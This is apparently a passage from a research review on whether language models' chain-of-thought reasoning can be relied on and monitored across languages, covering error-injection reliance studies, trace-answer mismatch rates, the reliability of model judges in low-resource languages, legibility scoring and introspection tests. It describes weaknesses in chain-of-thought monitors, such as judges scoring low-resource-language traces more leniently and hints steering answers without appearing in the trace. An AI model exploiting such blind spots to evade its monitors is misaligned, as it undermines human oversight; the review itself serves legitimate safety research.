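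Removing the first third of the reasoning did surprisingly large damage, given that the conclusion was still there. The cut may have disrupted how these models produce an answer, for example by making them restart their reasoning, rather than depriving them of information. Error injection seems to have had a similar side effect. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on Russian problems fell by 32 points, but it copied the injected wrong number in only 6% of cases, so most of the new errors were other numbers or unusable answers.

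Memory could also explain why R1-Qwen-32B resists errors in English, the original language of the problems, but results from Liu and colleagues suggest otherwise. They changed a number in questions that the model had solved without a reasoning trace. Again without a trace, the model gave the old answer in 32% of English cases, 31% of German ones and 28% of Chinese ones. If memory were protecting its English answers, it should protect the German and Chinese ones about equally well, yet the model copied the injected error in 43% of German cases and 59% of Chinese ones. This isn't conclusive, because the model may have solved more problems without a trace in English. Liu and colleagues did not test the Qwen3 models.

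### Faithful use or shallow reading

Even a reliable difference in copying would be hard to interpret as a difference in faithfulness. In the kitten example, a model that answers 46 has used the last number in the trace and ignored the sum before it. A model that answers 40 may have checked the sum and followed the reasoning more closely, but the test scores it as less faithful. Zhao and colleagues partly acknowledge this by calling copying a "surface-level" kind of faithfulness. So R1-Qwen-32B's low copying rate in English could mean that it uses its English traces better, not that it relies on them less.

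*Faithfulness as Information Flow* distinguishes properties that the test conflates. A trace is necessary if changing it changes the answer, sufficient if it determines the answer, and complete if it contains everything in the prompt that affected the answer. Copying shows only that one number in the trace influenced the answer. That number may not have been part of the reasoning that produced the original answer, because models often keep writing long after settling on an answer, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes.

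Changing an earlier step would distinguish copying from following the reasoning. The experimenter could replace "3 × 7 = 21" with "3 × 7 = 24", delete everything after it, and let the model continue in the same language. A model that builds on its written steps would get 7 + 24 + 12 = 43. A model that checks them would correct the mistake and get 40, ideally with the correction written in the trace. If it wrote 40 without mentioning the mistake, the number would have come from somewhere other than the written steps. Running this test on the same problems in English and Thai would show whether R1-Qwen-32B explicitly corrects errors in one language and builds on them in the other.

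## Reliance on written reasoning when knowledge is thin

Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Reliance Hypothesis* that models rely more on their written reasoning when they can't recall the answer. If a model remembers which religion a festival belongs to, a mistake in its written reasoning may hardly affect its answer. Models know less in Yoruba than in English because they have seen less Yoruba text, so their Yoruba answers to factual questions should depend more on written reasoning. The amount of text should have little effect on this reliance when a question requires calculation in any language, such as how many kittens a family has.

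### Four ways to damage a trace

Resck and colleagues tested this on 1,347 MMMLU exam questions in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. The questions covered four subjects that mainly require knowledge (clinical knowledge, professional medicine, world religions and global facts) and four that mainly require reasoning (high school mathematics, college mathematics, abstract algebra and formal logic). The models were Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-Expanse-8B, which do not produce long reasoning traces on their own, so the prompt asked them to think step by step. The researchers translated both the prompt and the opening words of the trace, so the question language and the reasoning language changed together and the results can't separate their effects.

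They altered each finished trace in four ways:

- Early Answering keeps only the first third of the trace.
- Filler Tokens replaces every character with a dot.
- Adding Mistakes replaces one word with its opposite.
- Paraphrasing rewords the first three quarters and lets the model write the rest again.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, made the last two kinds of edit. The paraphrases, which should preserve the meaning, changed the answer in 16% of cases, twice as often as the deliberate mistakes did. Resck and colleagues therefore treat the paraphrases as another form of damage.

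After each edit, the researchers put the model's original answer $a$ back at the end and computed its probability again. Let $x$ be the question, $c$ the original trace and $c'$ the altered one, with $z = P(a \mid x, c)$ and $z' = P(a \mid x, c')$. The three measures of reliance are

$$\Delta p = z - z', \qquad \Delta \log p = \log z - \log z', \qquad \Phi = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \arg\max_v P(v \mid x, c') \neq a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

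If the probability of the answer falls from 0.90 to 0.30, $\Delta p$ is 0.60 and $\Delta \log p$ is log 3, or 1.10. $\Phi$ is 1 if another option is now more likely. Resck and colleagues mainly use $\Delta \log p$. $\Delta p$ can't exceed the starting probability, which is lower in languages with little text, and $\Phi$ doesn't detect drops that leave the answer unchanged.

### The slope on knowledge questions

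Resck and colleagues define a language's resource level, $\mathrm{RL}$, as the base-10 logarithm of its number of tokens in CulturaX, a large collection of web text. English has a level of 12.45 and Yoruba 4.63. For every model $m$, subject $s$ and language $\ell$, they averaged the reliance scores and fitted

$$\bar y_{ms\ell} = \alpha_m + \gamma_s + \beta\,\mathrm{RL}_\ell + \varepsilon_{ms\ell}$$

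The terms $\alpha_m$ and $\gamma_s$ account for general differences between models and between subjects. The slope $\beta$ is the change in reliance for each tenfold increase in text, and a negative slope means reliance is higher where there is less text. The table gives the slopes for $\Delta \log p$.

| Change to the trace | Knowledge subjects | Reasoning subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | −0.08 | 0.24 |
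| Filler Tokens | −0.15 | 0.08 |
| Adding Mistakes | −0.16 | 0.01 |
| Paraphrasing | −0.22 | −0.03 |

English and Yoruba are 12.45 − 4.63 = 7.82 orders of magnitude apart. With a slope of −0.16, a one-word mistake should lower the log-probability of the answer by 0.16 × 7.82 = 1.25 more in Yoruba than in English. The observed difference was 1.2. A difference of 1.25 corresponds to a factor of $e^{1.25}$, or about 3.5, so a mistake that didn't change the probability of an English answer would cut the probability of a Yoruba answer to less than a third of its original value.

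Few answers behave like this average. Resck and colleagues split reliance $F$ into how often the probability moves and how far it moves when it does:

$$\mathbb{E}[F] \approx P(F > \tau) \times \mathbb{E}[F \mid F > \tau], \qquad \tau = 0.01$$

On knowledge subjects, a one-word mistake in the reasoning trace changed the probability of 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. The size of these changes showed no significant trend across languages. In low-resource languages, models therefore relied on the trace for more of their answers, but no more heavily for each one.

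A gap of 1.2 spread over 35% of the answers implies that the Yoruba answers that moved fell by an average of at least 3.4 in log probability, which divides their probability by about 30. A few answers whose probability fell almost to zero could account for most of that drop. An answer counts as having moved even if its probability falls only from 0.99 to 0.98, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the reasoning determined 35% of the Yoruba answers. In world religions, the subject with the steepest trend, the mistake changed the answer in about 10% of cases in Yoruba and 2% in English.

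### Reasoning subjects and early answers

On reasoning subjects, no slope for $\Delta \log p$ was significantly negative. Resck and colleagues had predicted this, since a model has to work out such answers in every language. For one-word mistakes, the average was flat because two trends offset each other. As text became scarcer, the share of affected answers rose, but the average size of the drop shrank. The share rose about half as steeply as on knowledge subjects.

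The same pattern appears in individual questions that a model answered in both English and Yoruba. On knowledge subjects, the mistake changed only the Yoruba answer in 80 cases and only the English answer in 9. On reasoning subjects, the figures were 73 and 40. Yoruba answers changed more often in both types of subject, but the gap was much larger on knowledge subjects.

The Early Answering results don't fit the hypothesis well. On reasoning subjects, cutting the trace lowered the answer's probability more in high-resource languages, and on knowledge subjects there was no significant trend in $\Delta \log p$. Differences in trace length could have explained this, but controlling for the number of tokens hardly changed the slopes. Perhaps the later parts of an English solution contain the actual calculation, while a weak Yoruba solution makes little progress, so cutting it removes less.

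On knowledge subjects, the two tests that remove text (Filler Tokens and Early Answering) also give weaker support than the two that corrupt it (Adding Mistakes and Paraphrasing). For Adding Mistakes and Paraphrasing, the slope was significantly negative on all three measures. For Filler Tokens, it was significant only for $\Delta \log p$, and the slope for changed answers was almost zero. For Early Answering, the slopes for $\Delta p$ and changed answers were positive. A model that can't recall an answer should do worse when it loses its reasoning, not only when the reasoning contains an error. Part of the trend may therefore come from models being more easily misled by odd text in a language they know poorly.

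### Confidence as a link between text and reliance

Resck and colleagues suspected that less text leads to less knowledge, which lowers the model's confidence and makes it rely more on the trace. To test this, they added confidence to the regression and measured how much the slope shrank. If the slope is $\beta_1$ without confidence and $\beta_2$ with it, confidence accounts for $(\beta_1 - \beta_2)/\beta_1$ of the original slope.

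For one-word mistakes on knowledge subjects, the probability of the final answer accounted for 87% of the slope, and the logarithm of that probability accounted for 70%. Confidence over the whole reasoning trace accounted for 5% at most. These shares are imprecise because confidence and resource level rise together, and their effects are hard to separate with only eight languages. For Filler Tokens and Paraphrasing, the share for answer probability was 125% and 141%, which can't be literal shares of an effect.

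Confidence also predicted reliance much better between languages than within them. The correlation between the log-probability of the answer and reliance was −0.97 across the eight language averages, but averaged −0.01 among answers in the same language. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across groups disappears or reverses within each group.

Suppose, for example, that a model gives 100 answers in each of two languages, and that within each language a mistake in the trace affects sure and unsure answers equally often.

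| | Sure answers affected | Unsure answers affected | All answers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource language | 4 of 80 (5%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 5% |
| Low-resource language | 14 of 40 (35%) | 21 of 60 (35%) | 35% |
| Both together | 18 of 120 (15%) | 22 of 80 (27.5%) | 20% |

Within each language, the trace affected unsure answers at the same rate as other answers. The language averages and the combined figures in the last row suggest that uncertainty leads to reliance only because the low-resource language has more unsure answers and more affected ones.

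Resck and colleagues consider this compatible with their hypothesis, because a lack of knowledge in a whole language would produce differences between languages but not between answers in the same language. But their hypothesis is about knowledge of the particular fact in question. A model presumably knows some facts in Yoruba and not others, so it should rely more on the trace for the facts it doesn't know. The missing association within languages is evidence against that version of the hypothesis, unless the confidence measure is a poor guide to what the model can recall.

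Measured confidence may well be a poor guide to recall, because the researchers measured it after the model had written its trace. By then the text often points clearly to one option, and the median probability of the answer, rounded to two decimals, was 1.00. Asking the model for an answer before it reasons would be a better test. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) give some reason in *Reasoning Theater* to expect a difference between individual questions. They trained a probe to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from its hidden states while it worked on English exam questions. In traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, the model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation less than half as often as in other traces.

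Resck and colleagues conclude that confidence alone can't explain the contrast between subjects either. The probability of the final answer rose with resource level at nearly the same rate on knowledge and reasoning subjects, while reliance changed with resource level mainly on knowledge subjects. Confidence could still explain the contrast if low confidence increased reliance only on questions a model might answer from recall, but they would then need to explain why confidence works differently in the two cases.

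The trace may also help a model recall a fact, rather than construct an argument in place of one it doesn't remember. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) tested models on factual questions, and in one of its datasets about 90% of these needed only a single step. It found that reasoning helped mainly by making stored facts easier to retrieve. A model answering in Yoruba might write down related facts until it retrieves the right one. Changing a word in the trace could disrupt that search just as it would disrupt an argument. Both accounts predict that models rely more on the trace when knowledge is hard to reach, but if the trace aids recall, the written steps are partly memory cues and need not justify the answer.

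### How firm the trend is

The trend depends heavily on Yoruba. Six of the eight languages have resource levels within 2.5 orders of magnitude of each other, and Yoruba alone accounts for 59% of the variance in resource level. To account for the small number of languages when testing for significance, Resck and colleagues recomputed each slope for all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight resource levels to the eight languages and counted how often the result was at least as extreme as the real one. This guards against a chance pattern, but it can't show that the amount of text causes the trend, since Yoruba also differs from the other languages in grammar, in how the models split it into tokens, and in its cultural distance from largely Western exam questions.

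The measure of resource level is also doubtful for Yoruba. A level of 4.63 corresponds to about 43,000 tokens, the length of a short book, and the models almost certainly saw more Yoruba than that. If the true amount were larger, the difference between English and Yoruba would remain, but the slope per tenfold increase in tokens would be steeper.

A more serious problem is that many outputs were unusable. An output counted as valid if it contained both a trace and a marked answer, and the share of valid outputs fell from 97% in English to 35% in Yoruba. The Yoruba share was 69% for Qwen, 53% for Gemma, 13% for Llama and 4% for Aya. Aya's 4% is about 54 answers spread over eight subjects, yet they have the same weight in the average as Qwen's 930 or so.

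Resck and colleagues repeated the analysis with various corrections and subsets. The last column converts each knowledge slope for one-word mistakes into a factor between English and Yoruba, using the same calculation that gave 3.5.

| Correction or subset | Slope, knowledge | Slope, reasoning | Factor, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.16 | 0.01 | 3.5 |
| Each question compared with itself across languages | −0.14 | −0.02 | 3.0 |
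| Confidence of each answer held constant | −0.14 | 0.02 | 3.0 |
| Amount of text changed by the edit held constant | −0.08 | 0.05 | 1.9 |
| Correct answers only | −0.08 | 0.02 | 1.9 |
| Edits that changed a single word | −0.10 | −0.02 | 2.2 |
| At least 30 answers per model, subject and language | −0.08 | −0.03 | 1.9 |
| Gemma and Qwen only | −0.06 | 0.00 | 1.6 |

The knowledge slope is negative in every row and significant in all except the one for correct answers. The difference between knowledge and reasoning subjects is no longer significant in the last three rows. The direction of the trend is fairly well supported, then, but a factor of 3.5 is probably too high. The factor is 1.6 with the two models that produced enough Yoruba answers. Qwen, which produced the most, showed no correlation between resource level and $\Delta \log p$ on knowledge subjects when Resck and colleagues averaged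 over all four interventions.

The editing model, Qwen2.5-14B, changed a single word, as instructed, in 67% of the English traces but in only about half of the Bengali and Swahili ones, and some of its Swahili edits rewrote or cut most of the trace. Larger edits do more damage, so holding edit size constant halves the slope. Counting the changed words also doesn't show that the editing model chose the right Yoruba antonym. Filler Tokens avoids this problem because it requires no editing model. With it, the difference between knowledge and reasoning subjects was significant in 19 of 21 analyses. This strengthens the case for a difference between the subjects, but gives less support to the rise on knowledge subjects, whose slope in $\Delta \log p$ shrank from −0.15 to −0.01 when only Gemma and Qwen were included.

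### Why grade-school maths may behave differently

Zhao and colleagues report stronger reliance outside English in their maths tests, which conflicts less than it seems to with the flat slopes on reasoning subjects. Their evidence was clear in only two of eight models and showed no steady rise as text became scarcer. They also counted how often a model copied a wrong number, which is closer to the share of affected answers than to an average drop in log-probability. The share of affected answers did rise on the reasoning subjects.

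Problem difficulty could explain more of the difference. Liu and colleagues found that models often solve easy problems before the trace states the answer, especially in languages with plenty of text, but rarely do so with hard ones. Easy maths may therefore be like a knowledge question, which a model can answer without the trace in English but not in Swahili. College mathematics and formal logic would be hard enough for a small model to need the trace in every language. If so, a model relies on the trace when it can't recall the answer or quickly calculate it internally.

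This reading fits the general pattern but not the details. R1-Qwen-32B answered from incomplete traces nearly as well in Chinese as in English, yet it copied the wrong number far more often in Chinese. Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the interventions. A false total at the end of a trace gives the model a wrong answer to copy, whereas an antonym in the middle only makes the text less coherent. Testing both edits on easy and hard maths problems with the same models would show which explanation matters more.

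### Whether monitoring works best where models know least

Resck and colleagues suggest that reading a model's chain of thought may be most informative in low-resource languages, where researchers have tested it least. They add that testing only in English may understate how much models rely on their reasoning in other languages, at least on knowledge questions. When more of a model's answers depend on its chain of thought, an error or harmful plan there is more likely to matter, and a reader is more likely to find what produced the answer.

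The advantage shrinks when unusable outputs are counted. Out of 100 Yoruba questions, about 35 produced a trace with an answer, and a one-word mistake changed roughly 35% of those answers, or 12. In English, 97 questions produced valid output, and the mistake changed 4% of the answers, or about four. The comparison is rough, because the first share covers all subjects and the second only knowledge subjects, but it reduces a ninefold difference to a threefold one. Accuracy among the valid Yoruba outputs was also just 31%, with 25% expected from guessing, so a monitor might learn why the model went wrong, but most of the traces it read would lead to wrong answers.

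Someone or something also has to judge the trace, and in large systems this is usually another language model. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) found that such evaluators give the same content higher scores in languages with less text. A Yoruba trace could therefore influence the answer more than an English one and still be more likely to pass inspection. A separate threshold for each language could correct some of this bias, but these thresholds can fail on text that mixes languages.

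A model may rely on its written reasoning and still leave out something that influenced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, placed hints in English prompts and found that a hint can change the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions the hint. For instance, the hint might lead the model to discuss only the facts that favour one option.

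Model size may matter most to whether these results hold for future models. All four models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may remember more in every language. Boppana and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. On English exam questions, they could often predict its answer from its hidden states near the beginning of the trace, well before a second model could infer it from the text. On harder graduate-level science questions, the answer became predictable from the hidden states and from the text at about the same pace. Smaller versions of the model showed less of a gap between the two methods on the exam questions, which suggests that they needed the written steps more.

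*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tried a similar test on a 7B model and did not find the early answers. A quarter of the way through the trace, its probe identified the final letter in 29.4% of cases, compared with 26.7% for always choosing the most common letter. One of the study's planned checks failed in this experiment, so the result is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the idea that small models reach their answers later.

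OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models also get better at reasoning without a written trace as their pretraining improves, and predicts that this will make monitoring through the trace harder. The problem would then extend from remembered facts to questions a model has to work out. A larger model that has learned enough Yoruba to recall the answers may depend on its Yoruba traces as little as the small models depended on their English ones.

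## Whether the written reasoning supports the answer

Resck and colleagues altered models' traces and ran the models again. A reader usually can't do that and can only check whether the trace leads to the answer. *Beg to Differ* (Ovalle, Ross and colleagues, 2025) examined about 65,000 traces to find how often they led to the answer. Six versions of Llama and Qwen wrote the traces for GlobalMMLU exam questions in English, Spanish, Ukrainian, Arabic, Hindi and Korean. The questions were mostly about history, geography and society.

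### Inferring the answer from the trace

The test treats a trace as an argument with its conclusion missing:

1. Command-R+, a model from Cohere, translates every non-English response into English.
2. The researchers remove the final answer.
3. A judge reads the question, the options and the remaining text, then picks the option that the text supports or marks the text as inconclusive.
4. The trace counts as a mismatch if the judge's choice differs from the model's answer.

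Human annotators judged a small sample. Llama-4-Scout, one of the six tested models, judged the rest. The table shows averages over the six models, in percent.

| Language | Accuracy | Mismatch, all answers | Mismatch, right answers | Mismatch, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| Spanish | 84.7 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 12.3 |
| Ukrainian | 82.1 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 13.9 |
| Arabic | 79.7 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 18.2 |
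| Hindi | 78.2 | 6.2 | 1.9 | 21.4 |
| Korean | 79.6 | 10.9 | 7.9 | 22.5 |

Ovalle and colleagues conclude that mismatches are at least twice as common in non-Latin scripts as in Latin ones. Depending on the model, the rate was 4.1% to 7.4% in the four languages with non-Latin scripts and 1.3% to 3.5% in English and Spanish, which makes the non-Latin rate 1.9 to 3.2 times as high. Much of the gap comes from Korean. Without it, the ratio falls to between 1.6 and 2.2, and only two of the six models reach 2. Ukrainian is written in Cyrillic but had nearly the same rate as Spanish, so the script itself probably isn't the cause.

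Mismatches occurred with both right and wrong answers, but the languages differed mainly in the wrong ones. Among right answers, every language except Korean had a mismatch rate between 1.3% and 1.9%. The Korean rate was higher largely because of world history, where the judge found mismatches in 44% to 51% of the correct Korean answers, compared with at most 2% in any other language. All six models had this high rate in Korean world history, although they answered 77% to 86% of the questions correctly. A fault in the data, such as Korean answer options in a different order from the English ones, would explain this better than bad reasoning.

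Wrong answers had many more mismatches than right ones in every language, and the models gave more wrong answers in Hindi than in English. The difference in accuracy explains about half of the overall gap in mismatch rates between the two languages. If the models had been as accurate in Hindi as in English, with the Hindi mismatch rates for right and wrong answers unchanged, the overall Hindi rate would have been 0.878 × 1.9 + 0.122 × 21.4 = 4.3%, not 6.2%.

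Ovalle and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between the trace and the answer could warn users that the answer is unreliable. On these averages, answers with mismatched traces were wrong about half the time in English and three quarters of the time in Hindi, compared with 12% and 22% of all answers. But 90% of the wrong answers in English and 79% in Hindi had traces that supported them, so the warning would miss them. In the Swahili kitten problem, for example, the trace supported the model's wrong total.

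### Types of error

The researchers drew up a list of error types from about 100 traces and had the judge apply it to the rest. Ambiguous facts made up 24% of the errors it found, unsupported claims 23% and illogical leaps 18%. Other types included contradictions, irrelevant content and traces that ended with several answers. In one Korean example, Llama-3.3-70B had to estimate what share of the world's population lived in poorer countries in 1997. Its trace listed both 40% and 55% as possible and ended with the conclusion that more data was needed.

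Unsupported claims are hard to avoid when answering factual questions, since a model that remembers a fact often has nothing more basic to cite. In a Ukrainian example, the judge objected that the trace gave no data for its claim that Africa has the fastest population growth, though many textbooks would also state this without data. Qwen3-32B had fewer mismatches between its trace and its answer in five of the six languages when it used its thinking mode. But the judge still found unsupported claims in 27% of its thinking-mode responses in Ukrainian and Korean, compared with 18% in the other four languages.

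### How a model can rely on a trace that doesn't support its answer

Resck and colleagues found that models relied more on their written reasoning in languages with less text, at least on knowledge questions. This is compatible with more frequent mismatches outside English, because a reliance test measures whether changing the text changes the answer, while Ovalle and colleagues tested whether the text implies the answer.

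Suppose a question asks which river flows through Baghdad, and a model gives the right answer in both Korean and English.

| | Korean | English |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | The city's founders built it near the ruins of Ctesiphon. | Baghdad lies on the Tigris. |
| Answer | Tigris | Tigris |
| Does the trace imply the answer? | Only to a reader who knows where Ctesiphon was | Yes |
| Altered trace | The city's founders built it near the ruins of Babylon. | Baghdad lies on the Euphrates. |
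| New answer | Euphrates | Tigris |

In Korean, the model can't recall the river directly, and the name of the ancient city helps it retrieve the answer. The answer depends on the trace, but most readers couldn't infer the answer from the text. In English, the model can recall the river directly and gives the same answer when the trace is altered, even though the original trace fully supported that answer.

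The measured rates are also compatible, because even in Korean about 89% of traces supported the answer. A model could therefore rely on its traces more often in Korean than in English and still contradict them more often. In an individual case, though, a mismatch does suggest weak reliance. If a trace clearly supports option B and the model answers C, the answer probably didn't come from the trace.

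### How well the judge reads

In the human sample, two annotators chose the same option in 80% of cases. The Llama judge matched the option they agreed on in 15 of 24 cases, or 62.5%. Across the full set of traces, the judge's option matched the tested model's answer about 95% of the time. If those 24 cases were typical, people would have chosen a different option from the tested model's answer in nearly a third of all cases, compared with about 5% for the judge.

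The judge was instructed to infer the most likely answer even from weak or confused reasoning, which may explain part of this difference. The analysis also kept only cases with a valid letter from A to D. If that rule applied to the judge's choices, it removed the traces that the judge found inconclusive. The mismatch rates would then count traces that lean towards another option but not those that support none.

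The judge can also flag a mismatch where there is none. In the Ukrainian trace about population growth, the reasoning is against option A (Africa has the lowest economic growth) and for option D (its growth is steady). The judge inferred A, although its own explanation fits D better.

Even a few such false alarms could produce a gap between languages. Let $p$ be the true share of mismatches, $s$ the share of them that the judge detects, and $f$ the share of sound traces that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

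$$m = p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

Suppose 3% of traces are real mismatches in both English and Hindi, and the judge detects 80% of them. The measured mismatch rate would be 3.4% in English if the judge's false alarm rate there were 1%, and 6.3% in Hindi if it were 4%. This difference of three percentage points in the false alarm rate would almost double the measured rate, and a check on 24 traces is much too small to detect it. Translation errors could also cause false alarms. A native speaker found errors in 2 of 30 Spanish translations, but the researchers did not run the same check on Hindi or Korean.

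Evidence from other tasks gives some reason to expect such differences. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) examined whether a model judges the same content in the same way when it appears in different languages. It used Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. For example, a judge that approves 80% of items in every language would agree with itself by chance in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of comparisons. If it agrees in 85%, kappa is 0.17/0.32, or 0.53. GPT-4o scored highest in the study, with 0.54 on yes-or-no judgements and 0.32 on grades. So its yes-or-no judgements may have agreed quite often, but far from always.

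*When Languages Disagree* (2026) points out that a judge's agreement across languages doesn't make it right. The unmodified judge had a kappa of 0.55 and an accuracy of 56% on one test, but a kappa of 0.24 and an accuracy of 74% on another. A judge can make the same mistakes in every language, or do well on average while giving different verdicts on different translations.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. One found that judges agreed less with people in Bengali and Odia, and another found that GPT-4 gave higher scores than people did, mostly in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. Zhou, Resck and colleagues likewise found that model judges score the same content higher in languages with less text. Judges could miss weak arguments by scoring them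 too high, but they could also wrongly flag sound ones, so the net effect on mismatch rates is hard to predict.

Most of the 33 papers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but often not in the languages where errors were most likely. One paper built a judge for five languages but validated it only in English. Of the eight papers with no validation, three judged text in low-resource languages.

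Ovalle and colleagues translated the traces into English, which lets the judge work in its strongest language but means that their test measures how convincing the translation is. The annotators also worked from the translations, so the study doesn't show how well Korean or Hindi speakers would judge the originals.

### When the reasoning leaves the user's language

A trace can fully support its answer and still be useless to someone who can't read it. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) therefore give each trace separate scores from 0 to 4 for legibility (how easily the user can follow it) and coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning it contains). Gemini 2.5 Pro assigns both scores. It rates only traces for difficult problems that the tested model solved, so that the scores reflect transparency rather than ability.

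A trace in a different language from the prompt gets 0 for legibility, however clear it is. In one example, the prompt asks in English for the longest side of a right triangle, and the model derives it in German. The trace scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

Neither score measures whether the trace agrees with the answer. In another example, the trace derives the correct length of 5, then wrongly rejects it in favour of 2.92, but the model still answers 5. This trace gets full marks on both scores, but the judge used by Ovalle and colleagues might well infer 2.92 from it and count a mismatch.

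Emmons and colleagues justify the language rule by assuming that the first person to monitor a model is its user, who reads the trace without a translation tool. They also think a monitor should flag an unexpected change of language as an anomaly. They acknowledge that the rule may not suit models that reason mainly in one language whatever the task, and say that a later version could accept any high-resource language.

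The five models tested scored between 97% and 100% of the maximum for legibility. But the problems came from tests written almost entirely in English, so the language rule hardly affected the scores. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes switched to Chinese, and the other models never switched languages. A model that always reasons in English would score 0 on every Swahili prompt.

For such prompts, the rule can penalise the reasoning that works best. In Barua and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B solved 71 of every 100 Swahili maths problems when it reasoned in English and 21 when it reasoned in Swahili. The 71 English traces would all get 0 for legibility, while the 21 Swahili traces could all get 4, and the 79 Swahili failures wouldn't count. Developers comparing reasoning languages therefore need to see accuracy alongside legibility scores. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, English reasoning helped more on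 expert-level science questions than on grade-school maths. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, checked its work and abandoned failed approaches more often in its English traces.

The same study found a weakness of English reasoning that partly supports the rule. In low-resource languages, 77% of QwQ-32B's wrong answers to grade-school maths problems came from mistakes in translating the question into English, compared with 30% in high-resource languages. GPT-4o mini classified the errors, so these shares are approximate. A monitor that reads only the English trace would see a coherent solution to the wrong problem. A Telugu speaker could notice the misreading only if they also understood English.

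Scoring legibility separately for the user and for whoever monitors the model would be more informative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the monitor is typically another frontier model, which reads an agent's actions and reasoning. That monitor may well judge an English trace more reliably than a Swahili one. The score could also distinguish reasoning that stays in English from reasoning that suddenly changes language midway, since only the change is a sign that something unusual has happened.

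### Which languages monitoring tests cover

Recent evaluations give little information about monitoring outside English. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models, many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. The abstract doesn't mention the languages of the tests, so we can't tell from it whether the trend is the same for a model that reasons in Hindi. AISI does use five languages in its RealityTest benchmark, which checks whether AI systems disclose their identity when asked.

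The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and that tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber risks are mostly in English. The brief covers the safety of models' responses and what the models can help people do, but it does not discuss monitoring of reasoning traces.

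The Forum's evidence on judges is still relevant to reasoning traces. In joint tests of model safeguards led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, model judges and human experts disagreed in several of ten languages, most often in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese is a high-resource language, so abundant training text doesn't guarantee a reliable judge. The Forum recommends validating judges separately in every language and reporting results by language. For reasoning traces, that would mean having native speakers judge untranslated Korean or Telugu text, with samples far larger than 24.

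## Introspection and honesty tests outside English

A developer who has no reliable judge for a Telugu trace could ask the model whether it knows the answer, or how it would respond to a given question. The model's report is more informative than an outsider's guess only if the model has information about itself that the outsider lacks. Published tests of this privileged access appear to cover only English. Tests of honesty, such as whether a model admits ignorance or gives in to a mistaken user, cover more languages.

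### Comparing a model with its near twin

A model's statements about itself may match its own behaviour better than they match another model's simply because the two models learned different things. Ruling this out requires comparing the model with one that is almost identical. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) made such a comparison using 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, in English only. Some were versions of OLMo-2 that differed only in their random starting values.

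The researchers used pairs of sentences, $S_1$ and $S_2$, of which one is grammatical. They measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities of the sentences:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

For the other measure, they asked questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2", averaged over both orders of the sentences. They then correlated model A's answers with the direct preferences of every model, including A. If A can introspect, its answers should match its own preferences better than they match a near twin's. Suppose the correlation is 0.20 with A's own preferences, 0.15 with an unrelated model's and 0.20 with its twin's. A would look introspective if compared only with the unrelated model, but its answers match its twin's preferences just as well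 as its own, which shows that A has no special access to its own preferences.

The models judged grammar well by both measures, but on the 294 pairs they disagreed on, the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A model's answers matched its own preferences no better than they matched those of a very similar model. A second experiment, which asked which of two words better continues a text, had the same result. It included nonsense sentences and random word sequences, where two models can't agree merely because both know the right answer.

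These low correlations make a small advantage hard to detect, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger or closed models might do better. They also suggest that Binder and colleagues found a positive result because Binder's models were trained to predict their own behaviour and the experiment did not fully control for how similar the compared models were.

### Grammar questions in 101 languages

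In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) extended the two measures to 101 languages. The two sentences in each pair differ in one inflection, such as "remain" and "remains". The question is always in English and names the language. The study compares the accuracy of the two measures but has no twin comparison, and Chen and Jumelet say it does not test privileged access.

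The table shows results for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B, in percent. The last column gives the share of above-chance accuracy the model loses when it has to answer a question. The overall averages imply the approximate figures in the third row.

| Web text in the language, in tokens | Languages | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, asked | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | 7 | 95.2 | 91.4 | 8 |
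| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 92.5 | 88.1 | 10 |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 81.2 | 72 | 30 |
| Up to 10 million | 36 | 61.7 | 57.0 | 40 |

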